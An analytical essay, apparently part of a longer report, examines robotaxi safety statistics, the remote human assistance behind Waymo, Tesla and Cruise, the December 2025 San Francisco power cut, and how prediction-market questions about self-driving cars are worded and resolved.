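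Professional drivers are another sensible comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared robotaxis in San Francisco with human Uber drivers, and found that Waymo's early driverless cars crashed less often per mile while Cruise's crashed significantly more often. Waymo's record therefore doesn't show how safe self-driving cars are in general. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so nobody can do the same calculation for them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the types of crash that each company's cars have, which doesn't require mileage but can't show whether the cars crash more or less often than people.

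### Easier roads, empty cars and too few deaths

Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. The benchmarks partly address this by leaving out freeways and using the same areas, but they can't match every condition. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones, which suggests that Waymo's cars spent much more of their time on slow streets. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones, so there is no sign that its cars drive mainly at easier hours. Waymo's figures include almost no driving in snow and don't cover freeways, where its cars have had some of their worst recent trouble.

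Another objection is that robotaxis often have nobody inside to injure. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes, 31 had no occupants. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes. This is a good reply, but the size of the reduction also depends on which miles the crashes are divided by. If 48% of miles are empty everywhere, as they were in California in the third quarter, dividing all injury crashes by only the miles with a passenger on board gives a rate about 66% lower than the human one. The rate over all miles is fine for a passenger choosing between a taxi and driving, but a city asking whether robotaxis will reduce injuries needs to account for the empty miles.

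Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison with human drivers for deaths, and says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Even two fatal crashes would not be significantly fewer than the expected six. Waymo had three crashes that caused serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, apart from any cases where it couldn't get the police report. A death rate much higher than that of human drivers is therefore very unlikely, but the claim that robotaxis save lives is still an inference from the data on serious injuries.

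All these figures also average over years of software releases. They won't include a fault introduced in the next release, and they don't include the school-bus errors, which caused no known collisions.

### When a person is watching

Tesla's best-known safety figures come from customers' cars. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) reports that, for driving off highways, Tesla claimed about 5.1 million miles per major collision with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) switched on, compared with 0.7 million for American drivers. Tesla's figure measures the software and the driver together, because someone was in the driver's seat throughout, ready to brake. It therefore doesn't show that the car alone is seven times safer than a person.

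The driver's share could be very large. Suppose that the software alone would have a major collision every m miles, and that drivers prevent a fraction q of them. The observed distance between collisions is then m/(1 − q). Setting this to 5.1 million gives:

| Share of collisions that drivers prevent | Miles per major collision for the software alone |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2,550,000 |
| 86% | 710,000 |
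| 99% | 51,000 |

If drivers prevent about 86% of the collisions the software would otherwise have, the software alone would be as safe as Tesla's American benchmark. If they prevent 99%, it would collide about fourteen times as often as the benchmark. Tesla's figure is compatible with all three rows, so it can't support a forecast that the car will be safe with nobody watching.

As *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* notes, the human benchmark includes many old cars with no modern safety equipment, and Teslas driven by hand would be a fairer comparison. Drivers can also switch the software off when the road looks difficult, which would leave it with the easier miles. The mix of roads changes too. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter by a persistent critic of Tesla, reports that city driving rose from 36% to 42% of the software's miles in about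 a year. Crashes in which airbags went off while a Tesla driver-assistance system was in use rose much faster, to 950 in the first nine months of 2026, by Motorhead's count from NHTSA's files. Part of that rise must come from more driving, but Motorhead finds that crashes grew faster than miles. The worst cases are difficult to check because the federal records are partly blacked out, as Hill and Parkinson (2026) report in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

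We can learn about the software from supervised driving by counting the interventions and working out what would have happened without them. Waymo did this in its 2020 paper for the 6.1 million miles with trained drivers. After each takeover, it simulated what the car would have done if left alone and counted any simulated collision alongside the real ones. The result depends on the quality of the simulation, but it does measure the car's own driving.

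An outsider could do a rougher version by counting emergency takeovers. *Will we conclude Tesla launched level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025?* (2025), a question on the forecast-betting site Manifold, proposed such a standard for Tesla's taxis. People have a non-fatal crash about every half a million miles, so a supervised car should go hundreds of thousands of miles between real-time interventions before anyone treats it as human-level. By the same reasoning, even a perfect record over fewer than 100,000 miles would be weak evidence. The standard is strict, because some interventions would not have prevented a crash. It also depends on how often the person in the car had to step in, a figure the question's creator repeatedly criticised Tesla for not publishing.

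## Does a car that asks people for help count as driverless?

Every American company with driverless vehicles relies on staff who help the vehicles remotely, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo has already fulfilled some of the old forecasts of driverless taxis if "driverless" means that the driver's seat is empty, but all of them remain unfulfilled if it means that the car operates without human help.

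### How a Waymo gets an answer

Much of the public detail comes from letters that seven companies sent to Markey in early 2026. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compared its remote staff with the dispatchers who advise human truckers. Waymo's reply, in the same set of letters, gives the fullest description of a robotaxi service. A request for help goes like this:

1. The car meets something ambiguous, and its software sends a request. It may do so even when it could confidently proceed.
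2. Waymo's system passes the request to a free assistant whom the company has certified for that kind of question.
3. The assistant looks at the scene and answers the question or suggests a path.
4. The car, which has been controlling its own driving all along, follows the advice or rejects it.
5. The assistant goes back into the pool and waits for a request from any car.

The exchange takes seconds on average, and Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases the car resolves the problem before an answer arrives. Some requests are as simple as checking whether the cabin is clean. In harder cases, an assistant may suggest a route around an obstacle. In one of Waymo's examples, the car waited before taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

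Nobody at Waymo watches a particular car throughout its trip. A more senior team, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions, the police and towing. This team also has the only tool that comes close to remote driving, which lets them prompt a car stopped in a lane of a fast road to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, they had used it only in training.

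Markey's office worries about delays on the data link and cites research suggesting that a lag of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo's median one-way lag is about 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from those in the Philippines. These delays would matter a great deal if the staff were steering, but they matter much less for advice, as long as the car checks the advice against its sensor data when the advice arrives.

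That check doesn't always work. Markey's office points to the Waymo in Austin that followed wrong advice and passed a school bus, and uses the case to question the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice.

### How many people, and how often

Waymo (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The fleet drove over 4 million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. Having 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, so there were about 340 miles and 34 rides for each hour an assistant worked.

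Waymo refused to tell Markey how often its cars send requests, calling the figure a trade secret, and the other six companies also withheld theirs. California's figure for Waymo is 4.9 stops for remote help per 1,000 miles. At that rate, an assistant supporting 340 miles an hour would handle fewer than two such stops an hour, plus an unknown number of requests from cars that didn't stop.

Cruise disclosed more, but only after The New York Times reported in November 2023 that it had 1.5 operations workers for every car and that they stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, replied that the cars were getting remote help 2% to 4% of the time. The company said the cars got help once every four to five miles and that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars.

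Cruise's rate of once every four to five miles is 200 to 250 times per 1,000 miles, more than 40 times the California figure for Waymo. The true gap in how much the two companies' cars depend on people is probably much smaller, because Cruise counted every session, including those its cars began before it was clear they needed help, while the Waymo figure covers only cars that stopped. Nobody outside Waymo can calculate the true gap.

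The staffing ratios are also closer than they look. If Waymo's cars average 20 mph, they need about 1,200 cars moving at any moment to cover 4 million miles a week, or 17 for each assistant. If Cruise's ratio referred to cars on the road, it was about the same.

Cruise's figures also show that such a system may have little spare capacity. An assistant with 15 to 20 cars, each needing help about 3% of the time, is busy about half the time. If every car needs twice as much help, the assistant has no time left.

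### Doors, tow trucks and firefighters

Waymo's cars sometimes need physical help that remote staff can't give. Brooks describes an app called Honk, through which Waymo can pay a gig worker about $20 to close a door that a passenger has left open. Tow truck drivers use the same app to find cars with more serious problems. The Voice of San Francisco reports that at a March 2026 hearing, city supervisors and Waymo also discussed using companies such as DoorDash to help stalled cars. Other workers clean the cars and plug them in.

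Brooks points out that a conventional taxi needs none of these outside services, because its driver does that work. A fair comparison between a robotaxi and a taxi would therefore count not only the remote assistants but also the people who provide these services, and Waymo doesn't publish their number.

Police officers and firefighters, who don't work for Waymo, also move its stalled cars. Waymo has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its vehicles. According to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, city officials and Waymo agreed at the March hearing that the company relied too much on emergency workers.

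### The power cut of 20 December 2025

On the Saturday before Christmas, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Some traffic lights were dark by noon. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as the law requires, and in some cases to check with a person before crossing.

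This worked for several hours. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). By about 5 pm, however, the cars were sending far more requests than usual and getting answers late, according to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Cars waiting for an answer stood still at intersections. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

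Such a system can fail suddenly because many cars share the same assistants. Suppose that 70 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 140 a minute. At 130 requests a minute, no car waits long. At 150 a minute, the queue grows by 10 cars every minute, and after an hour 600 cars are waiting. On an ordinary day, cars need help for mostly unrelated reasons, so requests arrive fairly evenly. A power cut makes hundreds of cars need help at once, and the resulting traffic jams probably generate more requests.

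Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more from which they could not proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car after the rest, up to about 64 stops. Waymo cautions that the 1,593 stops include some that happened for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion.

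*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. When the first fire engine reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm, a Waymo was in the way, and firefighters had to spend time moving it. Shortly after 5:14 pm, a stalled Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire near Grant Avenue. The city recorded 42 incidents that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved public transport, and one vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

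Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and mostly waited on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. In the end the mayor contacted the company directly. The hotline had also failed in June 2025, when Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor. So although the dark traffic signals were unusual, Waymo had six months' warning that its phone line couldn't handle an emergency.

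At a state hearing on 9 January 2026, Waymo did not disclose how many of its cars had stalled, Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company released the figures three weeks later.

Waymo's fix alerts staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It also lets staff mark a whole region as having a power cut, which gives the cars enough context to cross more signals without checking. Brooks interprets the old confirmation request as a debugging feature that Waymo should have made unnecessary before deploying so many cars. Waymo similarly calls it a precaution from its early days that it had not yet adapted to its current scale. The safety of the fix depends on how often the person's answer had corrected the car, which Waymo hasn't published. If the answer was almost always "go ahead", the fix adds little risk. Otherwise,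 it reduces blocked junctions but adds some risk of collisions.

During the power cut, Musk posted that Tesla's robotaxis were "unaffected" (Fortune, 2025). But Tesla's taxis in the Bay Area had a person in the driver's seat who could drive through junctions where the traffic lights were out.

### Who was watching in Austin?

Tesla's first monitors in Austin sat in the front passenger seat. People who followed the launch disagreed about whether this counted as supervision. Daniel Reeves, who had to settle the question for a bet on Manifold, argued that the answer depended on what the monitor's stop control did. If it worked like an emergency brake and the monitor had to keep watching the road, the car was supervised. If it only told the car to stop as soon as it safely could, the car was still handling the danger itself.

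Reeves suspected that the monitors were of little use in an emergency, because a touchscreen is too slow to prevent the worst accidents. They were more useful when a car got stuck or a route included a highway, and they could slide over into the driver's seat. Christopher Randles, another participant, objected that a company pays for a monitor because it needs to reduce a risk. Tesla has not published its intervention counts, which could have settled the argument.

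*Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) describes Tesla's first million unsupervised miles as driven without safety monitors in the vehicles, so the mileage figures don't show that nobody was watching remotely. A person in an office who followed a car's cameras throughout the trip and could brake would be supervising it just as much as a person in the passenger seat.

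In April 2026, Reeves considered three explanations for the empty driver's seats. Tesla might be supervising the cars remotely. It might be keeping the mileage so low that a serious crash was unlikely, even if the cars were somewhat worse than human drivers. Or the taxis might be running a much better version of the software than customers had, which Reeves thought the least plausible explanation.

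Tesla's growth since then weakens the second explanation but doesn't quite rule out the first. At 20 mph, the 558,000 miles driven in the best week Lambert reported take about 28,000 hours, so about 170 people would have to be on duty at all times to watch every car. That would be expensive, but a company of Tesla's size could do it. The best evidence that Tesla doesn't is its letter to Markey, where the company says that its remote staff work through a queue of requests and can't connect to a car at will.

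In the same letter, Tesla says that its staff, unlike Waymo's, can as a last resort take over a car that has stopped or is moving at 2 mph or less, and drive it at up to 10 mph. In July 2025 a remote driver took a Tesla up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, and in January 2026 another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Both cars had a monitor on board and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Electrek (2026) reports a third such crash, in Houston, and by November Motorhead had counted five interventions by remote drivers in Tesla's federal crash reports.

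### Four ways to decide

Four tests are in use for deciding whether services like these are driverless.

Brooks compares a service with what its makers promised, and uses the label "hemming and hawing" for an apparent success that was supposed to need no human intervention but relies on undisclosed human help. This rule holds forecasters to their promises. A company that promised a car without a driver shouldn't get credit for moving part of the driver's job to an office. But the rule treats a worker who shuts a door much like one who prevents a crash. "Undisclosed" is also no longer quite fair to Waymo, which published an explanation of its remote assistance, with videos, in May 2024 and has since given its staff numbers, though it still doesn't disclose how often they help. The table below uses this original rule, not Brooks's looser one from mid-2026.

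Under the SAE standard, the answer depends on who performs the driving in real time. Waymo had the testing company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance in 2025, partly to confirm that it was not remote driving, and the audit confirmed this. The standard is clear and doesn't depend on what anyone once promised, but it doesn't account for how often a car needs advice or how much depends on that advice. For example, when the Waymo in Austin passed the school bus, the software was driving, but a person had made the key decision.

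Reeves asks whether an accident would have followed if nobody had been watching. Whether the watcher ever used the brake doesn't matter. If the car would have hit a child who ran into the road, it needed a watcher, even if no child ever did. Reeves also requires the car to be at least as safe as a human driver. This standard addresses what most passengers care about, but outsiders rarely have the intervention data to apply it.

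The economic test is how many staff each car needs. A taxi with a full-time remote watcher saves no labour, even if its front seats are empty. Brooks also considers the rate of human intervention the key measure for the industry, because it determines whether the companies can make money. At an assumed $30 an hour, Waymo's remote assistants would cost less than a dollar per ride, so their cost would not prevent a large service. The cost of the roadside workers is unknown, and an average staffing ratio doesn't show how many extra staff a night like 20 December requires.

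| Test | Waymo | Tesla in Austin, without monitors | Cruise in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help from people (Brooks's original rule) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The system does the driving in real time (SAE) | Passes | Passes, except while remote staff drive the car | Passes |
| No accident if nobody watches, and at least as safe as a person (Reeves) | Passes, on its crash record | Unclear, because Tesla publishes too little | Fails on safety, although nobody was watching |
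| Few staff per car (economic) | One remote assistant per 43 cars, plus an unknown number of roadside workers | Unknown | One remote assistant per 15 to 20 cars, but 1.5 operations workers per car |

The tests give the most conflicting results for Cruise. It passes SAE's test because its software did the driving, but it fails Reeves's because of its crash record. It also had more workers than cars (1.5 per car), although a company still developing its service would naturally have more staff than one that has finished.

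Waymo fails only Brooks's test, and the power cut shows why people who agree on the facts still disagree about Waymo. By Reeves's standard, the evening was almost a success, because cars that got no answer stood still and didn't crash. But his test counts accidents, so it misses the harm a stationary car does to people elsewhere. For the crew of the delayed ambulance, the evening was a failure caused by a service that couldn't manage without its staff.

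The test should depend on the wording of the forecast. Musk's 2019 version, in which "no one needs to pay attention", is about supervision, so Reeves's test fits it best. A forecast of a million robotaxis is mostly about scale, so the number of staff per car matters. Brooks's strict rule applies to forecasts of a car "without human intervention", such as Daimler's, and Waymo's service doesn't meet those forecasts.

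Private owners have no fleet staff to call on. Cybercabs have no steering wheel or pedals, and Musk said on 3 December 2026 that Tesla would sell a few that month. *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (Modern Robotics, 2026) reports that Tesla's staff currently move stuck cars remotely, and that the software to let owners do this themselves is not finished.

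## How can a forecast be worded so that partial success can be judged?

The arguments over remote staff and stop buttons began after the cars were on the road. Hardly any forecaster had said in advance which kinds of human help would make a prediction wrong, so people who agreed on the facts could disagree about who had been right. Some people wrote down their terms for judging the outcome beforehand, usually because they were betting on it. Their questions show how much careful wording can settle and how it can still go wrong.

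### The clairvoyant test

Decision analysts, who study how people should choose when they are uncertain, test the wording of a question by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the world, including the future. The question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what the writer meant.

The question "Will there be self-driving cars by 2020?" fails the clairvoyance test. A clairvoyant would know exactly which streets Waymo's cars drove on in October 2020 and who was in them, but would still have to ask whether a taxi counts and whether a few suburbs of Phoenix are enough. Musk's 2019 forecast of a million robotaxis also fails, even though it has a number and a date, because some people took the million to mean cars with the right hardware and others took it to mean taxis in service.

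A forecast can pass the clairvoyant test and still be badly wrong. In January 2016 Musk tweeted that in about two years a Tesla's "summon" feature should work "anywhere connected by land & not blocked by borders", for instance with the owner in Los Angeles and the car in New York. Apart from "about", the wording is clear enough for a clairvoyant to judge without asking what it means. Daniel Reeves, who quotes the tweet in *We Regret To Inform You There Will Be No Tesla Robotaxis*, a post in his newsletter AGI Friday, offered at the time to eat his hat if it came close to being true.

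A question that passes the clairvoyance test also needs a source that both sides accept, because real judges are not clairvoyant. "Will Tesla's taxis average 500,000 miles between emergency interventions?" is clear, but Tesla doesn't publish the figure, so nobody outside the company could settle a bet on it. *In how many US metropolitan areas will Tesla operate* (2025), a question on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, relied on information reported by Tesla. That rule probably prevents a lot of arguments, but it lets the company being judged supply the evidence.

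### Levels, Las Vegas and a $10,000 bet

One way to allow for partial success is to forecast a separate date for each stage. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will these degrees of self-driving car autonomy be developed* gives each SAE level its own date, so Level 4 can be resolved while Level 5 stays open. On a plain reading, Level 4 arrived no later than October 2020, when Waymo opened to the public in the Phoenix suburbs, and Level 5 still hasn't arrived. But the wording leaves unclear whether a car whose only Level 4 feature is self-parking would count.

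A forecast is easier to judge if it names a city. Barnett (2020), in *Longbets series*, asked Metaculus users whether driverless cars would be "commercially available" in Las Vegas by 27 May 2024. The question resolved "no". Zoox opened to the public there about 15 months after the deadline, with free rides between fixed stops. If it had opened in time, people would probably have disputed whether a free service is commercially available. Metaculus has asked the question again with a deadline in May 2029, and a company that charges fares would remove that doubt.

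John Carmack, a programmer best known for the game Doom, and Jeff Atwood, who co-founded the programmers' website Stack Overflow, have a bet about self-driving cars. According to Atwood's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, Carmack wins if cars "meeting SAE J3016 level 5" are commercially available to passengers in major cities by 1 January 2030. A major city is any of the ten most populous in the United States. The loser gives $10,000 to a charity that the winner chooses.

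Waymo already meets the bet's condition about cities. It carries the public in six of the ten: Los Angeles, Houston, Phoenix, San Antonio, San Diego and Dallas. The passenger picks a destination and can ignore the road. But Waymo's cars stay inside its service areas, which makes them Level 4 by definition. If the two men stick to SAE's definition, Atwood wins unless the cars can also drive nearly everywhere else.

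Atwood's post also explains "completely autonomous" in plainer but looser words. The car must do all the driving "under all conditions – except in the case of natural disasters or emergencies", with no mention of all roads. Suppose that in 2029 Waymo drives anywhere in Phoenix, freeways included, in any weather. Carmack could argue that this meets the written definition in a major city. Atwood could reply that the sentence only paraphrases SAE's Level 5 and can't be weaker than the original. Atwood's reading seems stronger because the bet itself names Level 5, but Carmack would have a case.

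As of December 2026, Waymo fails even the looser version, since it has stopped driving on freeways. The exception for emergencies might excuse its trouble with floods and perhaps the San Francisco power cut, but it doesn't cover ordinary roadworks. The post also says that "zero human attention or interaction is required during the journey". Atwood almost certainly meant the passenger's attention, but he didn't specify that, and Waymo's cars sometimes need an answer from remote staff. Two friends betting for charity can probably settle this between themselves, but strangers with serious money at stake might not.

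### Reeves's market

Reeves tried much harder than most people to remove such gaps. In spring 2025, Musk was promising a robotaxi service with unsupervised driving in Austin that June. Reeves had publicly staked his credibility on the prediction that it wouldn't happen, and he opened a question on Manifold, where people bet with play money. *Will Tesla launch level 4 robotaxis this summer?* (2025) set the deadline at the end of August, which gave Musk some leeway.

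An early version of the question had eight rules, and several of them dealt with partial success:

- At least ten members of the public had to have used the service. A waiting list was fine if anyone could join it.
- A person in the driver's seat meant "no", even one who never touched the controls, because Reeves presumed that a company keeps a backup driver only if it needs one.
- Fixed routes meant "no", but a service limited to one reasonably large neighbourhood could count.
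- Remote driving meant "no", but Waymo-style advice was acceptable. Reeves added this rule after a trader asked about remote staff.
- If Tesla dropped the taxis and gave owners Level 4 cars that could go and fetch a friend by themselves, the answer was "yes".

Reeves also wrote down the question's purpose, which was to find out whether Tesla would catch up with Waymo in technology, though not necessarily in scale. A stated purpose is easy to leave out, but it helps a lot when something happens that the rules don't cover.

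Two such things happened almost immediately. In June Tesla opened its service to riders it had picked, many of them fans. Reeves inserted "non-handpicked" into the rule about ten members of the public, and explained on Manifold that he had written the rule before learning how Tesla would launch. The change was reasonable, because ten invited enthusiasts are not what people normally mean by "the public". He later decided that Tesla had met the revised condition.

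The other surprise was that Tesla put its safety monitor in the front passenger seat, when Reeves had rules only for a person in the driver's seat or in a distant office. He wrote that it was "like Elon Musk is trolling us to maximize the ambiguity". He answered that whether the cars counted as Level 4 depended on what the monitor's stop control did. This was true to the meaning of Level 4, but it made the question much harder to settle, because anyone on the pavement could see where the monitor sat but only Tesla knew exactly what the control did and how much the cars needed it.

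By April 2026 the list had grown to 14 points, followed by seven dated updates, all AI-written summaries of Reeves's comments. Reeves had told traders to ignore them and rely on the list. The title had also changed, from whether Tesla would launch to whether "we" would "conclude" that it had.

Some of the added rules were fairer than others. In November 2025 Reeves tentatively proposed that miles without anyone in the driver's seat should grow roughly exponentially in the year after the launch. The early rules required only that Tesla intend to scale up, which is a much weaker condition. In February 2026 he said he had always assumed that a Level 4 car must be at least as safe as a human driver, which SAE's definition does not require. Someone who had bet on "yes" after reading the SAE standard could object to this rule, unless they had also read that the question was about catching up with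 Waymo. Both rules could only make "yes" less likely, and Reeves had publicly predicted "no". He was unusually open about this, but it would have been better for someone with no stake to make the rulings.

He also planned to accept government certification as proof of Level 4, which turned out to be weaker evidence than it sounds. Since 28 May 2026, Texas has required companies to get authorisation for driverless commercial vehicles. But according to a summary that a trader posted on Manifold, applicants only have to give their own written assurances on a short list of points, and don't have to disclose anything about remote operation or interventions.

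Reeves's most useful addition was two default answers, because a question that depends on information one company keeps secret can otherwise stay unresolved indefinitely. If monitors were still in the cars a year after the launch, the answer was "no". If Tesla had removed them but had not been open about remote operation and disengagements by 22 June 2026, the answer was presumed to be "no".

On that date, Tesla North (2026) reported that Tesla had removed the monitors from its Austin service and expanded to Dallas and Houston with a relatively small fleet. Tesla had described its remote operations in its letter to Senator Markey but had not published its disengagements. It had therefore met only half of the condition, so the answer under Reeves's default was "no".

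By then Reeves thought much better of Tesla's software. In AGI Friday's *Teslapologetics* (May 2026), he rated the newest version, with several conditions, between Level 3 and Level 4. This didn't help the "yes" side, because the question was about August 2025. Even if Tesla reached Level 4 in January 2026, when it first ran taxis without monitors, it had missed the deadline. A careless judge might easily have relied on the cars' abilities in 2026 to settle a question about the previous summer.

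Reeves was less strict with another prediction. In April 2025 he wrote that Tesla would not reach Level 4 without lidar (which measures distances with lasers), radar and detailed maps. In AGI Friday's *Is Tesla Still Faking It?* (2026), he allowed himself "retroactive wiggle room": the prediction would also be right if Tesla managed without lidar but needed another year or so of progress in AI. Anyone can rescue a failing forecast this way, but Reeves at least told his readers he was doing it. He also kept a dated list of his views on Manifold, so they can check how his opinion changed.

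### An easier question about the same launch

Polymarket, where people bet real money, also had a question about the Austin launch. A "yes" outcome required Tesla to publicly launch a fully driverless taxi service by 30 June 2025. The terms allowed a person in the car or watching remotely for emergencies, as long as that person was not "physically positioned to take control" and did no driving in normal operation. They excluded services restricted to employees or invited testers, cars that delivered themselves from the factory, and the release of software to private owners.

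When the market put the chance at 14%, Musk called it a "money-making opportunity". According to Hetzner, one account spent roughly $50,000 on 420,000 shares at about 12 cents each. They would have paid out $420,000 if Tesla had met the terms. Tesla launched on June 22, but the price had fallen to 2 cents by the morning of the last day because rides were by invitation. Electrek's *Elon Musk said to bet on Tesla delivering Robotaxi in June* reports that it then fell below 1 cent. People eventually traded $11.9 million on the question, according to Accrue's *Will Tesla launch a driverless Robotaxi service before July?*.

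Electrek also says the launch didn't qualify because the employee monitoring the ride had a finger on a kill switch, but this is less clear. The terms explicitly allowed a person on board for emergency intervention, and it is debatable whether someone with a stop button but no steering wheel can "take control". If Tesla had opened the service to everyone in Austin, this clause could have caused the same argument that Reeves had. The question didn't need to be settled because the terms also ruled out a service limited to invited testers.

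The Manifold question *Will Robotaxis roll out in Austin as planned?* (2025) required SAE Level 4 or higher, rides for the public without a safety driver, and a launch by the end of June. It resolved "no" on 3 July.

| Question | Employee in the passenger seat | Hand-picked riders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, deadline 30 June 2025 | Allowed for emergencies, but not if placed to take control | Don't count | Price below 1% on the last day |
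| Manifold, "as planned", deadline 30 June 2025 | No safety driver allowed, with the passenger seat not mentioned | A closed testing group doesn't count | "No" after three days |
| Manifold, Reeves, deadline 31 August 2025 | Depends on what the stop control does | Don't count, by a later amendment | Still open after seven months, then "no" by default |

The quick questions could be settled quickly because they depended on something reporters could see, but their answers reveal less about the technology. Hetzner points out that Musk could have changed the outcome on the last day by opening the service to all of Austin. Many people would have won their bets, though the cars, the software and the monitors would have been the same. Polymarket's question was mainly about access, while Reeves's was about what the cars could do. Someone who wants to know both should ask both questions.

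Polymarket later asked a nearly identical question with a deadline of 30 June 2026, according to Struct, a site that lists prediction markets. Reusing the wording is a good habit because a different answer a year later then means that the service has changed rather than the definition.

### Loopholes, and rules that arrive late

Manifold's *Will Tesla serve more fully autonomous rides in 2025 than Waymo?* was at first meant to include rides in the Las Vegas Loop, a set of tunnels in which Teslas carry passengers. If Tesla had automated those cars, it could have collected an enormous number of rides on a closed track. The question's creator later excluded them, having decided that counting them went against the spirit of the question. Manifold's *Tesla has more fully autonomous rides than Waymo in 2026?* excluded Loop rides from the start, along with trips as short as crossing a parking lot.

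The new definition also has a loophole. It counts a ride, including one in a privately owned Tesla, if nobody in the car uses the steering wheel or pedals or actively monitors the driving, ready to intervene. Reeves wrote in May 2026 that in good conditions he now takes his eyes off the road for as long as the car lets him, although he is legally responsible for watching it. Taken literally, the definition might count some of his trips as fully autonomous, along with those of a driver who has fallen asleep at the wheel. It would work better if it also required that the carmaker allow the person to stop watching.

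A rule can also be so strict that nothing can meet it. Another question on Manifold required 10,000 Tesla rides by the end of 2025 with "no human available as a backup". Waymo has remote assistants and a roadside crew, so on a literal reading it couldn't have met this standard either.

Rules added late are easiest to defend when they close a loophole that nobody on either side was betting on, as with the tunnels. They are more suspect when they change how much the technology must achieve. In *Predictions in mobility technology*, a thread on an investors' forum run by the Motley Fool, a poster made the admirably specific prediction that by 21 June 2026 Tesla would "not yet have" 50 robotaxis in Austin with no employee on board, carrying the public for fares in an area of at least 35 square miles. A year later, in *Autonomous vehicle predictions 2026*, a poster concluded that Tesla had no such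 fleet, but described the required fleet as one that worked "most of the day", covered a "meaningful part" of the city and did "real mileage", none of which was in the earlier prediction. The conclusion may well be right, since the number of cars was apparently below 50, but a reader can no longer tell whether Tesla would have met the original terms.

Another weakness is that the prediction comes true if Tesla misses any one of these conditions, because it says that Tesla will not meet them all together. According to Tesla North, the service covered the whole Austin area by then, so Tesla had met the condition about area and missed the one about the fleet. Listing the conditions separately, each with its own answer, would have shown this, but a single "correct" does not.

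### From a car you own to a taxi you hail

The meaning of "self-driving car" has changed since the forecasts began. Most of the carmakers' predictions from 2013 to 2017 were about cars that people would buy, though Ford and nuTonomy were planning taxis. Musk's 2016 tweet was about summoning your own car. By September 2020, when isinlor and casens (2020) wrote *When will self-driving taxis be available to Metaculus users?*, it seemed natural to ask about taxis. Five years later Polymarket was excluding private owners' software altogether, and in June 2025 most headlines about whether Tesla had "delivered" were about rides in Austin.

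The change made sense because taxis came first, and questions about imminent events attract more forecasters than questions about distant ones. Waymo's passengers also get most of what people wanted from a self-driving car, at least inside the city. But taxis in Phoenix don't vindicate someone who forecast in 2016 that ordinary families would own such cars by 2021.

This drift in meaning usually helps the optimists, because driverless taxis arrived before driverless private cars, but it can also hurt them. Under Polymarket's terms, a Tesla that drove its owner across the country unsupervised wouldn't have counted, even though it would have fulfilled Musk's oldest promises. Reeves avoided this by including a rule for private cars in a question about taxis. Someone scoring an old forecast has to use what its words meant at the time.

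### Four questions in place of one

Suppose that at the end of 2026 somebody says of Tesla, as Musk has said in various forms for years, "full self-driving next year". The clairvoyant could not answer yes or no. But the statement can be split into four questions, all with a deadline of 31 December 2027:

1. **Private cars.** Can anyone who buys a new Tesla in at least one US state sleep through a whole trip between two addresses while the car drives, without adding the car to Tesla's taxi fleet? The owner's manual settles this.
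2. **Everywhere.** Does that permission cover at least 90% of public road miles in the 48 contiguous states, at night and in rain and snow as well as by day? The manual or Tesla's published map settles this.
3. **Taxis.** Can any member of the public hail a Tesla in at least ten US metropolitan areas, with no employee on board and no remote worker watching that car throughout the trip? Tesla's app and its written statements to regulators settle this.
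4. **Safety.** In the first 20 million miles that Tesla's taxis drive in 2027 under the conditions of question 3, in however many cities, do 20 or fewer crashes cause a reported injury? Tesla's published mileage and its crash reports to NHTSA settle this.

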